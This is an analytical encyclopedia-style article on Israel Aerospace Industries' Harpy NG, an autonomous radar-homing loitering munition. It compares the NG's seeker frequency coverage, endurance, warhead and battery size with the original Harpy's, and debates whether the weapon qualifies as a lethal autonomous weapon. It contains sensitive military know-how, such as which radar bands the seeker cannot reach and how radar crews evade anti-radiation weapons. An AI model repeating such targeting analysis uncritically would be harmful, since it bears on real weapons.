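# The Harpy NG: how Israel Aerospace Industries renewed its autonomous radar-attacking munition

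## The original Harpy and the task of attacking radars

The Harpy NG ("New Generation") is a loitering munition from the Israeli aircraft and weapons manufacturer Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. The Harpy NG is also an anti-radiation weapon, which homes on the radio energy a radar transmits, and it attacks without an operator choosing the target. IAI showed it at the Singapore Airshow in February 2016 as the successor to the Harpy, which IAI first tested in 1989. IAI kept the task and the manner of attack but changed the airframe and the seeker (the sensor and processor that find the target and steer the weapon towards it).

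### Why air forces attack radars first

Surface-to-air missiles that reach medium and high altitude mostly depend on radar. A search radar finds the aircraft, and a fire-control radar tracks it and guides the missile. Without these radars, the launchers are of little use against aircraft flying above the reach of guns and shoulder-fired weapons. According to the air power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, the coalition's first attacks on Iraq's air defences in the 1991 Gulf War targeted the radar-directed missiles, to make the airspace above 10,000 feet safe for aircraft. Azerbaijan used a similar sequence in its 2020 war with Armenia. It attacked Armenian anti-aircraft systems with the Harop, an IAI loitering munition, and according to Airport Technology (2022) this freed its larger armed drones to hunt artillery and armoured vehicles.

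IAI's interest in the problem goes back to Israel's losses. In *History of UAV Development in IAI & Road Ahead*, Tsach, Chemla and colleagues trace the company's drone work to the 1973 war, when Soviet-made missiles surprised the Israeli air force and restricted its operations. The first product was a decoy that imitated a combat aircraft. By 1982, IAI's Scout reconnaissance drone was helping Israeli forces destroy missile batteries in Lebanon.

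Military writers distinguish suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD) from their destruction (DEAD), though they often write the two together as SEAD/DEAD. Suppression puts radars and missile batteries out of action temporarily, while destruction does so permanently. The difference can be large, because a crew that switches off its radar has been suppressed but can still come through the war with its equipment intact.

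### The radar that switches off

The main American weapon for attacking radars has long been the AGM-88 HARM, a fast missile that a fighter launches towards a radar after detecting its signal. It works best against a radar that keeps transmitting. Iraqi crews tended to leave their radars on, Major General Bruce Carlson of the US Air Force explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dealing With Air Defenses* (1999). Serb crews in the Kosovo war of 1999 often waited until the last possible moment to transmit, fired or passed the target data to another battery, and shut down again. This made their fire less accurate, and NATO lost only two aircraft in about 35,000 sorties. But many batteries survived, and NATO had to keep flying dedicated missions against them long after its planners had expected to stop. "If they're not emitting, then you're not suppressing very much," Carlson said. The summary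 of RAND's *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (2002) also concludes that NATO never fully neutralised the Serb system.

It is less clear how badly a shutdown hurts the HARM itself. Bolkcom (2001), in *Electronic Warfare Is Dragging*, wrote for the US Congress that the missile quickly loses its guidance once the radar is switched off, even briefly. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the missile flies on to the radar's last known position, fast enough to arrive before the crew can drive away. These accounts are compatible if the stored position is often inaccurate, which seems likely when the radar has transmitted only briefly.

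A fast missile can help only so much, because after the radar comes on, the aircraft has to detect it, estimate its position and fire, and the missile then has to cover the distance. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) describes crews who transmit for perhaps a few seconds, which is too short for an aircraft to locate the radar and launch. Newer missiles may have lessened this problem. A sceptical blog post, Defense and Freedom's *Weapons munitions hype* (2008), cites a trade-press report that the AGM-88E version can hold its lock after the radar shuts down, though this is weak evidence of how well it does so.

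### A munition already overhead

A loitering munition avoids most of this delay because it is already in the area when the radar comes on. According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, the original Harpy's crew programmed a patrol area before launch, and the drone flew there by itself and circled for hours while its seeker searched for hostile emitters (devices that transmit radio energy, here mostly radars). If a radar came on, the drone dived at it. If the radar shut down before impact, the drone could break off and resume circling, so a brief shutdown did not waste the weapon. The Harpy was "fire and forget", meaning it needed no guidance from an operator after launch.

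The radar crew can either transmit and draw an attack, or stay silent for as long as the drones are overhead and let the other side's aircraft fly freely. IAI advertises the result as a "safe corridor" inside enemy airspace. Staying silent does save the radar, however, so if crews are disciplined, a weapon that homes only on transmissions will suppress more radars than it destroys.

It is unclear whether the original Harpy could hit a radar that had already stopped transmitting. Flight International reported that it could, but in the same article described improved homing sensors for attacking "non-radiating targets" as a possible future development. The second statement fits better with Defense Update, which described visual attack on silent radars as a proposal for follow-on systems.

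The method also needs many drones, because a patient radar crew can outwait a single one and the attacker has to launch before knowing which radars will come on. The United States had tried the idea in a missile called Tacit Rainbow, which proved too expensive and technically troublesome. Carlson thought in 1999 that it might deserve another look, provided the weapon was cheap enough to launch by the tens or hundreds. IAI had organised the Harpy on about that scale, with 18 drones to a truck and three trucks to a battery, or 54 drones in all, according to Defense Update. South Korea paid about $50 million for 100 of them in 1997, according to Flight International, which works out at roughly half a million dollars each.

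### Origins and baseline figures

The usual account is that Kentron, a South African state arms company, sold IAI the plans of its ARD-10 loitering drone in the late 1980s, and that IAI developed them into the Harpy, which it first tested in 1989. IAI's own account leaves out Kentron. Oakley's *Transforming Aerial Strike and Defense* repeats the company's claim that it invented this type of weapon in the 1980s. METIS's *Harpy* instead says the Harpy was derived from a German project, the Dornier DAR. The dates in Wikipedia's *Dornier DAR* do not rule this out, since Dornier designed its drone around 1985, but the German project ended in 1994 without entering service, by which time the Harpy was in use. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) puts the Harpy's entry into service in the early 1990s, and a Taiwanese thesis, *以色列海軍之研究*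 ("A Study of the Israeli Navy"), says IAI's missile division completed development in those years.

The published figures for this first generation disagree more than one would expect for a weapon so long on the market. They include frequency coverage, which is the span of radio frequencies, in gigahertz (GHz), that the seeker can receive, and endurance, which is the total time the munition can stay in the air, including the flight out. Some of the odd values come from *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), a survey of 24 weapons from open sources.

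| | Best-supported figure | Conflicting figures |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 135 kg: Defense Update, Flight International | 130 kg: StrategyPage; 114 kg: Watts and Bode |
| Length and wingspan | 2.1 m and 2.7 m: Defense Update | 2.41 m span: Watts and Bode |
| Warhead | 32 kg: Flight International | 15 kg: Defense Update; 23 kg: StrategyPage |
| Range | about 400 km, then 2 hours of loitering: Flight International | 200 km: Watts and Bode; 500 km: *以色列海軍之研究* |
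| Endurance | 4 hours or more, by calculation from the range | 6 hours: StrategyPage; 9 hours: Watts and Bode |
| Frequency coverage | 2–18 GHz, from reports on the 2016 successor | none found |

Some of these conflicts have a likely explanation. StrategyPage has probably confused the "existing Harpy" with the Harop, because the camera, 23 kg warhead and six-hour endurance it lists all match the Harop. Watts and Bode took their range and endurance from IAI's product page and their weight and wingspan from a US Army database. The nine-hour endurance is also StrategyPage's figure for the Harpy NG, so the catalogue entry seems to mix generations.

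The warhead's weight is harder to establish. Defense Update wrote in 2016 that the NG keeps its predecessor's "original" 15 kg warhead. Aviation Week's *New Birds of Prey From IAI MBT* says the same in almost the same words, so the two should probably count as one source. Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV* specifies 15 kg of explosives, "like previous models of the same family". The explosive filling may weigh 15 kg and the complete warhead 32 kg, but none of these publications makes that distinction, so any claim that the warhead shrank or stayed the same between generations is shaky.

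Flight International's figures are 400 km of flight and two hours of loitering. At the 185 km/h top speed that StrategyPage gives, the 400 km would take a little over two hours, for a rough total of more than four. On these figures, the thesis's 500 km cannot be the whole distance flown, because that would leave 100 km for two hours of loitering, and 50 km/h is implausibly slow for this aircraft. The 500 km may be a one-way range, or it may belong to another version. IAI upgraded the Harpy before the NG, and Flight International reported that the improved model had more range, longer loitering and better accuracy. "Original Harpy" can therefore refer to at least two versions of the weapon.

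The frequency figure is the least well supported. It became public when IAI launched the successor and compared it with the original. As the seller, IAI had some interest in how the original looked in that comparison.

### The Harop and the Mini Harpy

Most loitering munitions on sale today have an operator. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the report that accompanies Watts and Bode's catalogue, distinguishes the Harpy from them on this basis. IAI moved towards operator control with later designs. It first planned a Harpy with a datalink and a second, optical sensor. Flight International reported that crews would launch a "squadron" of these drones into an area, and a ground station or an aircraft would send them updates and set the order of attack.

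The Harop, a larger weapon, carries a daylight and infrared camera. The operator watches the picture over a satellite link and selects a fixed or moving target while the drone loiters. IAI calls a weapon "man-in-the-loop" if its operator picks the target or approves the attack during flight. Flight International's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* lists a 23 kg warhead, six hours' endurance and a 3 m wingspan. IAI later reused the Harop's airframe for the Harpy NG. Sources disagree on whether the Harop can also home on radar. Oakley says the camera replaced the Harpy's radio seeker, while The War Zone's *The Sound Of This Nighttime Suicide Drone Strike Is Absolutely Terrifying* lists a radar seeker as an option, alone or with the camera. Oakley's account seems more likely to be right, because IAI's *MSL Mini HARPY Brochure* (2025) advertises the Mini Harpy as the only loitering munition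 with both sensors, which would be an odd claim if the Harop had them too.

The Mini Harpy, which IAI announced in February 2019, is a much smaller electric drone. Army Recognition's *IAI's Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025) explains that its radio sensor finds a transmitting radar and points the camera at it, so the operator can still find the radar by eye if it shuts down. The IAI executive Boaz Levy described the intended targets as ones that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. According to a company statement quoted in Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, the operator keeps control until the last moment and can call off the attack, but IAI lists both "Fully Autonomous" and man-in-the-loop among the drone's features. The stated endurance has also changed, from 120 minutes at the announcement to one hour in the 2025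 brochure, while the product page gives "at least 80 minutes".

### What "Harpy" refers to

IAI launched the 2016 weapon as the Harpy NG but has since largely dropped the suffix. Its October 2025 brochure has "HARPY-NG" in the file name but only "HARPY" in the heading. IAI's current product page also uses the short name, as does *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a page by Palladyne AI, an American company that markets the weapon. The brochure almost certainly describes the NG, because it advertises the improvements made in 2016, including wide frequency coverage, longer range and extended loitering. It also draws on the older weapon's history, but exaggerates it. IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) claims over 40 years of field experience, which would mean the Harpy was in the field before its first test.

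IAI expands the "NG" in "Harpy NG" as "New Generation", Aviation Week expands it as "Next Generation", and some pages call the weapon the "Harop NG", presumably because of the shared airframe. Airport Technology dates the unveiling to the 2022 Singapore Airshow, which is six years too late. AIN's *New Loitering Munitions Feature in Growing IAI Portfolio* (2016) covered the weapon at the 2016 show, and the 2022 article quotes a phrase that also appears in IAI's launch announcement.

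Any Harpy delivered well before 2016, such as those China bought in 1994, must have been the original. A "Harpy" in a later report of a sale or strike could be either generation, since Watts and Bode list the older weapon as reportedly still in service with several air forces. IAI uses nearly the same phrase on its product page, "Operational with several Air Forces", but doesn't specify which Harpy those air forces have.

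## The new seeker and airframe: what changed in 2016

IAI spent more than two years developing the Harpy NG, according to Ynetnews, and presented it in Singapore as a "totally revamped" weapon. IAI's announcement lists two major changes. The seeker could receive much lower frequencies than before, "to deal with all types of air defence radars", and the weapon now used the Harop's airframe, which gave it more range, a higher ceiling and a longer loitering time.

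The announcement gives no performance figures for the NG. Those come from journalists who covered the launch and, later, from the companies that sell the weapon. FlightGlobal published the frequency coverage, and Ynetnews published most of the rest. The journalists probably got their numbers from IAI, so matching figures in two reports may not be independent. Space War's *Israel Aerospace Industries unveils new loitering munitions* and AIN's coverage both closely follow IAI's list of improvements.

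| | Original Harpy | Harpy NG |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency coverage | 2–18 GHz: FlightGlobal | 0.8–18 GHz: FlightGlobal |
| Endurance | about 6.4 hours, by calculation from Ynetnews | 9 hours: Ynetnews, StrategyPage |
| Loitering time | 2 hours, after flying 400 km: Flight International | about 6 hours: Defense Update |
| Speed | 185 km/h at most: StrategyPage | 120 km/h on average: Ynetnews |
| Altitude | none found | 15,000 feet: Ynetnews |
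| Warhead | 32 kg: Flight International; 15 kg: Defense Update | 15 kg: Defense Update, Ynetnews |
| Total weight | 135 kg: Defense Update | 160 kg: Ynetnews |
| Length and wingspan | 2.1 m and 2.7 m: Defense Update | 2.5 m and 3 m, from the Harop: FlightGlobal |
| Drones per battery | 54, on three trucks: Defense Update | 36, on three launchers: Ynetnews |

### Why air defence radars moved to lower frequencies

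A radio wave's length is the speed of light divided by its frequency, so a 10 GHz radar transmits waves 3 cm long and a 150 MHz radar transmits waves 2 m long. Short waves suit precise work because an antenna of a given size can focus them into a narrower beam. Long waves are better for distance because, according to the chart *Low Frequency Radar Bands*, the signal loses less energy on the way, a large antenna needs fewer elements, and amplifiers are more powerful and efficient at low frequencies.

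*The Need for SEAD Part II* (Pietrucha, 2016), written from the viewpoint of a US Air Force electronic warfare officer, describes how air defences traditionally divided the work between two kinds of radar. Early-warning radars at 2 GHz and below detected aircraft at long range but could not locate them accurately enough to shoot, so higher-frequency radars took over to guide the missiles. The original Harpy's lower frequency limit, 2 GHz, was almost exactly at this dividing line. It could therefore attack the radars that guided missiles and some search radars, but not most of the long-range radars.

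Stealth aircraft made those long-range radars more valuable. American designers had concentrated on hiding aircraft from the high-frequency radars that direct weapons, and Pietrucha argues that Russian and Chinese engineers responded by using lower frequencies, as the CIA had predicted in 1985. *VHF/UHF radar Part 1* (2002), an overview of German research, also describes low-frequency radars as potentially able to counter stealth and to detect low-flying targets beyond the horizon. By Pietrucha's count, Russia and China had built half a dozen new radars in the VHF band (30–300 MHz) by 2016, and had fielded a dozen in the UHF band (300 MHz–1 GHz) and the L band (1–2 GHz). The newer ones were mobile, and digital signal processing had made them more precise. Pietrucha was campaigning for more American spending on SEAD, so he had reason to stress the threat, but he also acknowledged that most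 low-frequency radars exist simply because their operators need long range.

Defense Update attributed the NG's new seeker to a "migration" of both target-acquisition and fire-control radars to lower bands. This is probably more accurate for target-acquisition radars. Most of the Soviet and Russian missile systems that Pietrucha lists tracked their targets in the C band (4–8 GHz) or the X band (8–12 GHz), and newer Chinese systems had moved to lower bands. But a radar that moves from X band to C band, or even to S band (2–4 GHz), is still within the range the original Harpy could receive. The new seeker makes a difference only when a radar drops below 2 GHz, and the radars known to have done so are mostly for surveillance.

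### What the extra 1.2 GHz takes in

FlightGlobal reported that the seeker's frequency coverage had widened from 2–18 GHz to 0.8–18 GHz. The added 1.2 GHz is small next to the original 16 GHz, but it includes the whole L band and the top 200 MHz of UHF because radar bands are much narrower at low frequencies. The longest wavelength the seeker can receive increases from 15 cm to 37.5 cm. *Low Frequency Radar Bands* lists long-range surveillance as the main use of both bands. If FlightGlobal's figures are right, the NG can threaten a class of radars that its predecessor could not.

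Extending the frequency range probably made the seeker harder to build. The highest frequency was 9 times the lowest in the original and is 22.5 times the lowest in the NG. A small antenna also measures the direction of longer waves less precisely. IAI's announcement does not include the seeker's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the NG would hit an L-band radar as reliably as an X-band one. The Harop's larger body may have left more room for antennas, but IAI cited only flight performance, maintenance and training as reasons for changing the airframe.

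Sources differ slightly on how new the seeker is. FlightGlobal wrote that the NG puts the Harpy's seeker into the Harop's chassis, which suggests that IAI reused the old one. IAI called the seeker new but also said it built on the earlier generation's capabilities. Because the seeker's coverage changed, IAI must at least have modified it substantially.

### The radars still out of reach

IAI's phrase "all types of air defence radars" does not fit the reported figures. The VHF band ends at 300 MHz, far below the NG's reported lower limit of 800 MHz. One of the best-known VHF radars is the Russian Nebo-M, which transmits at 133–144 MHz and 216–225 MHz according to Armada International's *Russian IADS Redux Part-3*. The seeker's lower limit is about 3.6 times the highest of these frequencies. Most of the UHF band is also out of reach, since the NG covers only the part above 800 MHz.

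This hardly matters for some VHF radars. Russia's ballistic missile warning radars are enormous fixed installations, and an attacker who knows where they are can hit them with an ordinary cruise missile. The Nebo-M is harder to hit this way because it is mobile. Armada International reports that Russia may have received eleven, and that several of a related model, the Niobium-SV, support its ground forces in Ukraine. Pietrucha describes the Nebo-M as a set of three radars, in the VHF, L and X bands. On the reported figures, the original Harpy could have attacked only the X-band radar. The NG could also attack the L-band radar, but not the VHF one.

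The upper limit of the NG's coverage is still 18 GHz, which may leave another, smaller gap. The K band begins at that frequency, and Pietrucha places the radars of two short-range Russian systems, the SA-8 and SA-19, in the Ku and K bands.

The importance of the VHF gap depends on the defenders' missiles. *Modern Russian and Chinese Integrated Air Defence Systems* (Bronk, 2020) explains that a radar-guided missile battery normally needs its own high-resolution fire-control radar to direct an attack. The NG can detect most of these radars. But some newer missiles carry their own radar and can find the target at the end of their flight. A battery can launch them using data from a distant early-warning radar, although Bronk expects fewer hits this way. A surviving VHF radar can also direct fighters towards the attacking aircraft. The NG could therefore silence many batteries in a modern, connected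 air defence and still leave the defenders able to track aircraft.

The gap may also have grown since 2016. Rakend P and Pandey (2025), in *Aero India 2025*, reported on a new Indian VHF radar whose developers say it can detect stealth aircraft at 400 km. China displayed an upgraded VHF radar, the JY-27V, in May 2025, according to EurAsian Times. L3Harris (2026), which is promoting a low-band jammer for the US Navy, says adversaries are still improving their long-range, low-frequency networks. IAI's wording has meanwhile become more cautious. In its 2025 brochure, the company promises "wide RF coverage" and effectiveness against "a wide spectrum" of air defence systems, but no longer mentions all types. The new wording may only reflect a change of copywriter, and IAI may have changed the seeker since the launch without publishing new figures.

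Besides covering a radar's frequency, the seeker has to pick out the signal and recognise it. Bronk points out that digital radars that hop between frequencies are harder to detect. IAI claimed an "improvement" of the frequency band as well as an extension, which might refer to this problem, but it did not explain what had improved. StrategyPage says the NG has much better electronics for detecting and identifying radars, but it gives no measurements either.

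### Six hours or nine

The second change was a larger airframe. The Harop is 40 cm longer than the original Harpy, with a folding wing of 3 m, and the NG is 25 kg heavier than the original, according to Ynetnews. The NG's altitude of 15,000 feet would put it out of reach of most guns and shoulder-fired missiles and give its seeker a line of sight to more distant radars. IAI advertised the higher altitude as an improvement, but without a figure for the original, it is impossible to tell how much higher it is.

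Endurance is better documented, but the published figures differ. Defense Update reported about six hours of loitering, and Ynetnews reported about nine hours in the air. Both can be right, because loitering time excludes the flight to the target area. That flight would then take about three hours and cover about 360 km at the average speed of 120 km/h that Ynetnews reported.

Flight International reported that the original Harpy could fly 400 km and then loiter for two hours. By a rough calculation, an NG flying the same distance at 120 km/h would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, leaving 5 hours and 40 minutes to loiter over the target. That is close to Defense Update's six hours and nearly three times the original's loiter time.

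Another possibility is that Defense Update used the Harop's total endurance and described it as loitering time. Six hours was a common figure for the Harop's whole flight, appearing in FlightGlobal's earlier article on that weapon, Fenix Insight's munitions database entry *Harop*, and Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. But IAI's *HAROP* (2025) now lists nine hours for the Harop, which makes nine hours believable for an NG with the same airframe. Palladyne AI's product page also lists missions of up to nine hours. The comparison table in the company's *Battle-Proven Loitering Munitions* lists 6–9 hours for both weapons, which could reflect different versions, or loitering time at one end and total flight time at the other. Nine hours is the best-supported figure for the NG's total endurance, while six hours of loitering is plausible but rests mainly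 on one report.

The size of this improvement depends on the figure used for the earlier Harpy's endurance. Ynetnews described the nine hours as 40 percent more than the previous model, which implies about 6.4 hours before. Brookings, drawing on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, says the Harpy could search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles (about 480 km). If the 2.5 hours cover the whole flight, the average speed would be about 190 km/h, slightly more than the top speed StrategyPage gives for the original. A propeller aircraft burns fuel much faster near its top speed, so Scharre's figures and the 6.4 hours could conceivably describe the same aircraft flown differently. They could also refer to different versions of the original.

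Measured against 2.5 hours, the NG's endurance would be 3.6 times as long, far more than a 40 percent increase. The 40 percent figure is safer because Ynetnews presumably got both endurance figures from IAI, measured the same way.

### Why 1,080 km is not the striking range

A munition flying at 120 km/h for nine hours covers 1,080 km. Palladyne AI gives the Harpy a range of 200–1,000 km, and Fenix Insight gives the Harop 1,000 km, so the largest advertised figures may be roughly this distance, rounded down. The range at which the weapon can usefully attack a radar is shorter, because it uses up some of that distance circling.

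In still air, the distance the NG can fly to its target area is its speed multiplied by the flight time left after loitering. With no loitering, it could reach a target area 1,080 km away, but it would arrive with no fuel to wait for a radar to come on. The distance falls to 840 km with two hours of loitering and to 360 km with six. IAI advertises both "longer range" and "extended loitering", and the NG offers more of each than the original, but not the maximum of both on the same flight.

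Because the NG flies slowly, a 30 km/h headwind would also cut its three-hour outward flight from 360 km to 270 km, and a detour around known defences would reduce its reach further. However, unlike a weapon that an operator steers, the NG does not have to stay within range of a control link.

Palladyne AI's lowest range figure, 200 km, is hard to reconcile with a nine-hour flight unless the weapon circles for most of that time. Watts and Bode's catalogue also lists 200 km for the older Harpy, so Palladyne AI may have combined figures for more than one generation under the name "Harpy".

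### The warhead

Palladyne AI's warhead figures suggest the same thing. It lists 16–32 kg for the Harpy, and the upper figure matches the 32 kg that Flight International gave for the original. The lower figure is also the bottom of its 16–23 kg range for the Harop. Fenix Insight gives the Harop a 15.2 kg warhead, while FlightGlobal's earlier article gave 23 kg, so IAI seems either to have lightened the Harop's warhead or to have offered two. The NG uses the Harop's airframe, so the simplest choice would be the lighter of the Harop's warheads. Defense Update and Ynetnews give 15 kg, so the NG's warhead most likely weighs 15 or 16 kg.

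It is unclear whether the NG's warhead is lighter than the original's, because the original's 32 kg may be the complete warhead and the NG's 15 kg only the explosive filling. If both figures measure the same thing, and Defense Update is wrong that the warhead carried over, IAI roughly halved it, which would have freed some 17 kg for fuel or equipment. That saving and the 25 kg increase in total weight could help explain the longer flight, though none of the published accounts makes that connection.

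A smaller warhead might be nearly as effective against a radar. Defense Update describes the original Harpy as exploding just above the radar to damage the antenna and the equipment around it. Antennas are exposed and hard to armour, so accuracy probably matters more than explosive weight.

### Fewer drones per battery, and a shared airframe

Ynetnews describes an NG battery as a command vehicle and three launchers with 12 drones each. That makes 36 drones, a third fewer than the 54 in an original Harpy battery, presumably because the larger airframe takes up more space on a truck. The reduction is significant because each drone can destroy only one radar.

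The NG's longer flight time partly compensates for the smaller number of drones. At a target area 400 km away, 54 original Harpys that could each loiter for two hours would provide 108 drone-hours. On the figures above, 36 NGs with 5 hours and 40 minutes each would provide about 204. A commander who launched them in turn could keep an area under threat for nearly twice as long, which is useful against radar crews who wait for the drones to run out of fuel. The older battery would still have had more drones to send against many radars transmitting at once.

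IAI also presented the common airframe as an advantage in maintenance and training. Defense Update noted that some customers already operated several IAI loitering munitions, and listed India as a user of both the Harpy and the Harop. Such a buyer could presumably use the same mechanics and many of the same spare parts for the Harop and the NG, although IAI did not estimate the saving. Training for the attack itself would overlap less, because only the Harop has an operator who selects the target during flight.

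## Attack without an operator: what the upgrade kept, and what it means for human control

The Harpy NG attacks in much the same way as its predecessor. Its crew gives it instructions before launch, and it then finds and strikes a radar by itself. The new seeker and airframe did not change this. Ynetnews also reported an improvement to the internal system that stores the crew's instructions, but this too concerns what the crew does before launch.

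### A mission from planning to impact

The crew first assigns the munition an area, where it automatically engages the emitters it finds, according to Defense Update. The crew also loads one or more attack scenarios, which Ynetnews reports can include a main target, a secondary target and a place to crash. Someone then decides when to launch and how many munitions to send, since the 12 in each launcher can be launched together or separately.

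After launch, the munition flies to the area, circles and listens. According to IAI's 2025 brochure, it then searches for radars, identifies and acquires them, and attacks, all on its own. It can dive vertically onto the radar. If it finds that the main target is missing, it attacks the secondary target or crashes in the preset area.

The last human decision in this sequence is the launch. From then on, the munition determines which signals count as targets, which one to attack, and when to attack or give up. If it circles until its fuel runs low, it could strike almost nine hours after launch.

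It is unclear whether the "main target" has to be a particular radar that reconnaissance has already found or can be any radar of a certain type. The answer affects whether the NG counts as an autonomous weapon. According to IAI's product page, the crew can launch the weapon without knowing where the target is, so on at least some missions the crew probably specifies only a type and an area.

### Operator control in IAI's other munitions

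IAI's later munitions generally give an operator more control in flight. The Harop's operator selects the target from a camera picture. The Green Dragon, a small electric munition for ground troops that IAI launched alongside the NG, sends its picture to a tablet-sized control panel. Its operator chooses the target and can still break off the dive. IAI presented this "abort and go around" function as a way to prevent unnecessary collateral damage and mistaken targeting.

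The operator's control over the Mini Harpy is less clear, because IAI promises control up to the last moment and also calls the weapon fully autonomous. Palladyne AI's *Mini HARPY* mostly resolves this by listing operator control and full autonomy as alternative modes. The page also lists an ability to abort and attack again, but it is unclear whether the autonomous mode includes it.

| Munition | Who selects the target | Last published chance for a person to intervene |
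|---|---|---|
| Harpy NG | The munition, following the crew's instructions | Launch: Ynetnews, IAI |
| Harop | The operator | During flight, when selecting the target: IAI |
| Green Dragon | The operator | Any time before impact: Defense Update |
| Mini Harpy | The operator or the munition, depending on the mode | Any stage of the attack, with an operator: Lappin |

IAI's launch announcement, product page and brochure do not mention any way to recall the Harpy NG or call off its attack. The omission is most telling in the announcement, which advertises an abort function for the Green Dragon a few paragraphs after describing the NG. This is still weak evidence that the NG has no such function, since IAI may have left a control link out of its advertising for security reasons. The NG can end a mission without attacking by crashing in a preset area, but the munition triggers this itself, and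 the crew has to choose the area in advance.

### Whether the NG is an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that people activate and that can then "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Lethal autonomous weapon*). The peace research institute SIPRI gives the common characterisation in nearly the same words, but adds that the weapon identifies its targets.

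The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called a similar draft characterisation by a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons "workable and principled". An earlier version, in the group's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

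The NG meets most of these conditions easily. The crew activates it by launching it, and it engages a target by diving and exploding. IAI describes it as "fully autonomous and independent", which rules out an operator's help in flight, and the brochure lists identification among the weapon's functions. Only selection is open to dispute, because people have already decided what kind of object the weapon should look for.

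Under the 2025 draft, a weapon used only to damage or destroy objects can still be a lethal autonomous weapon, so the word "lethal" does not by itself exclude a weapon that attacks radars. A strike on a radar may also kill its crew.

Researchers who discuss the Harpy mostly treat it as a special case among loitering munitions. Bode and Watts distinguish it from weapons with an operator, and Eurasia Review's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that some analysts consider it a lethal autonomous weapon. Some countries, according to the same article, reserve that term for machines with human-level cognition. Neither the NG nor any other radar-homing weapon meets that standard, so it does little to help decide how much control people should keep over such weapons.

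### The objection that the weapon is merely automatic

The main argument against calling the NG autonomous is that people have made the important choices. They decide that the target is hostile radars and where the munition may look for them. The munition then applies a fixed rule, much as a mine explodes when triggered. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, mentions this distinction between truly autonomous weapons and those that are "merely" highly automated.

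This objection is right that the NG need not be sophisticated, but the definitions above do not require sophistication. Mines can be very simple devices, yet *What are LAWS?*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), says that they "operate autonomously" once activated. The definitions depend on who picks the object that the weapon hits, and a crew that orders an attack on any hostile radar in an area has not picked a particular radar.

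Israel's delegation to the UN group used a similar test, though it was not discussing the Harpy. The delegate said the essential question was "who determines the target to be engaged" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript of the 1 September debate). If the attack's planners had determined the specific target, the delegate said, they had already made the critical judgement. This test would exclude a HARM fired at a radar that the pilot has detected, but not an NG launched without knowledge of where the radars are or which ones will transmit.

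The exemption's scope depends largely on what counts as a specific target. Norway's delegate took it to cover a particular vehicle or convoy, and said that "enemy vehicle" was too general a description to qualify. The group's chair later took a similar view, according to a United Nations transcript that was also automatically generated. The chair explained that people can exempt an attack by identifying a particular formation themselves, but that choosing a "category or class of targets" does not exempt the weapon if it selects which members of the class to attack.

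On this reading, an NG sent to hunt radars of a given type is an autonomous weapon. An NG sent against one battery that reconnaissance has already located is harder to classify. The exemption seems to apply to that attack, but the chair also said that how a system is characterised depends on what it can do, and the NG has the same capabilities on both missions.

### More time, more area and more kinds of emitter

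Even if the NG uses the same attack logic as the original, people may have less control over the result. The crew's decision depends on information that goes out of date during the flight. More can change during a longer flight, and a seeker that receives more frequencies picks up more kinds of emitter that it could mistake for a target.

The point about time is fairly strong, because if endurance rose by 40 percent, the longest possible gap between launch and strike rose by about the same amount. Crews can use less than the full nine hours by launching later or from closer. But militaries buy this weapon because it can wait a long time, so crews will probably use much of the extra time.

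The point about area is weaker, because people still draw the boundary. Longer range lets them choose a larger or more distant area but doesn't require it. Altitude may matter more, because the radio horizon at 15,000 feet is about 280 km away, and a sensitive enough seeker might receive signals from radars well outside the assigned area. IAI has not published how the munition treats these signals. Presumably it ignores them, since the assigned area would otherwise mean little.

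The new seeker can pick up more kinds of emitter because it covers the L band, which civilian radars also use. It may also be better at telling emitters apart, in which case the NG could make fewer mistakes than the original despite receiving more signals. Ynetnews says that the NG can "better identify" enemy radars, but it attributes the improvement to the wider frequency range. A wider range would explain why the seeker detects more radars, but it isn't evidence that the seeker confuses them less often.

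IAI has not published how the seeker classifies an emitter. A receiver can in principle compare features of a signal, such as its frequency and the timing of its pulses, with stored examples, but it is not public which features the NG uses or what it does with a signal it does not recognise. No error rates are available either, and it is unclear whether a crew can put individual emitters or places off limits. IAI's announcement and brochure do not mention artificial intelligence, so they do not support the claim that the seeker uses AI to tell civilian radars from military ones. The swarming software planned for the American version is a separate matter.

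### A radar that goes silent

If an air defence crew switched off its radar while the original Harpy was diving at it, the weapon could break off and resume circling. The NG probably can too, since IAI says it builds on the earlier weapon's capabilities, but the published descriptions of the NG cover only the later step, in which it turns to a secondary target or crashes.

If the munition breaks off its attack, it avoids hitting whatever now stands where the radar was, but it remains armed, and its next target may be one that nobody had in mind for that flight. How much this matters depends on what a "secondary target" is. If it is a fixed site whose coordinates the crew entered, a person chose the specific object, although some hours earlier. If it is another class of radar, the munition again selects the specific object, and its longer endurance gives it more time to do so.

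If the munition instead continues towards the radar's last known position, it could hit something else that has taken the radar's place. A Mini Harpy's operator could check the spot by camera before the strike, but the NG has no reported camera.

### A civil air traffic radar in the L band

Many long-range air traffic control radars transmit in the L band, at roughly 1.2–1.4 GHz. According to published figures, the Harpy NG can detect these signals, but the original Harpy could not. The danger to air traffic control radars is only partly new, because many airport radars transmit at 2.7–2.9 GHz, which the original could already detect.

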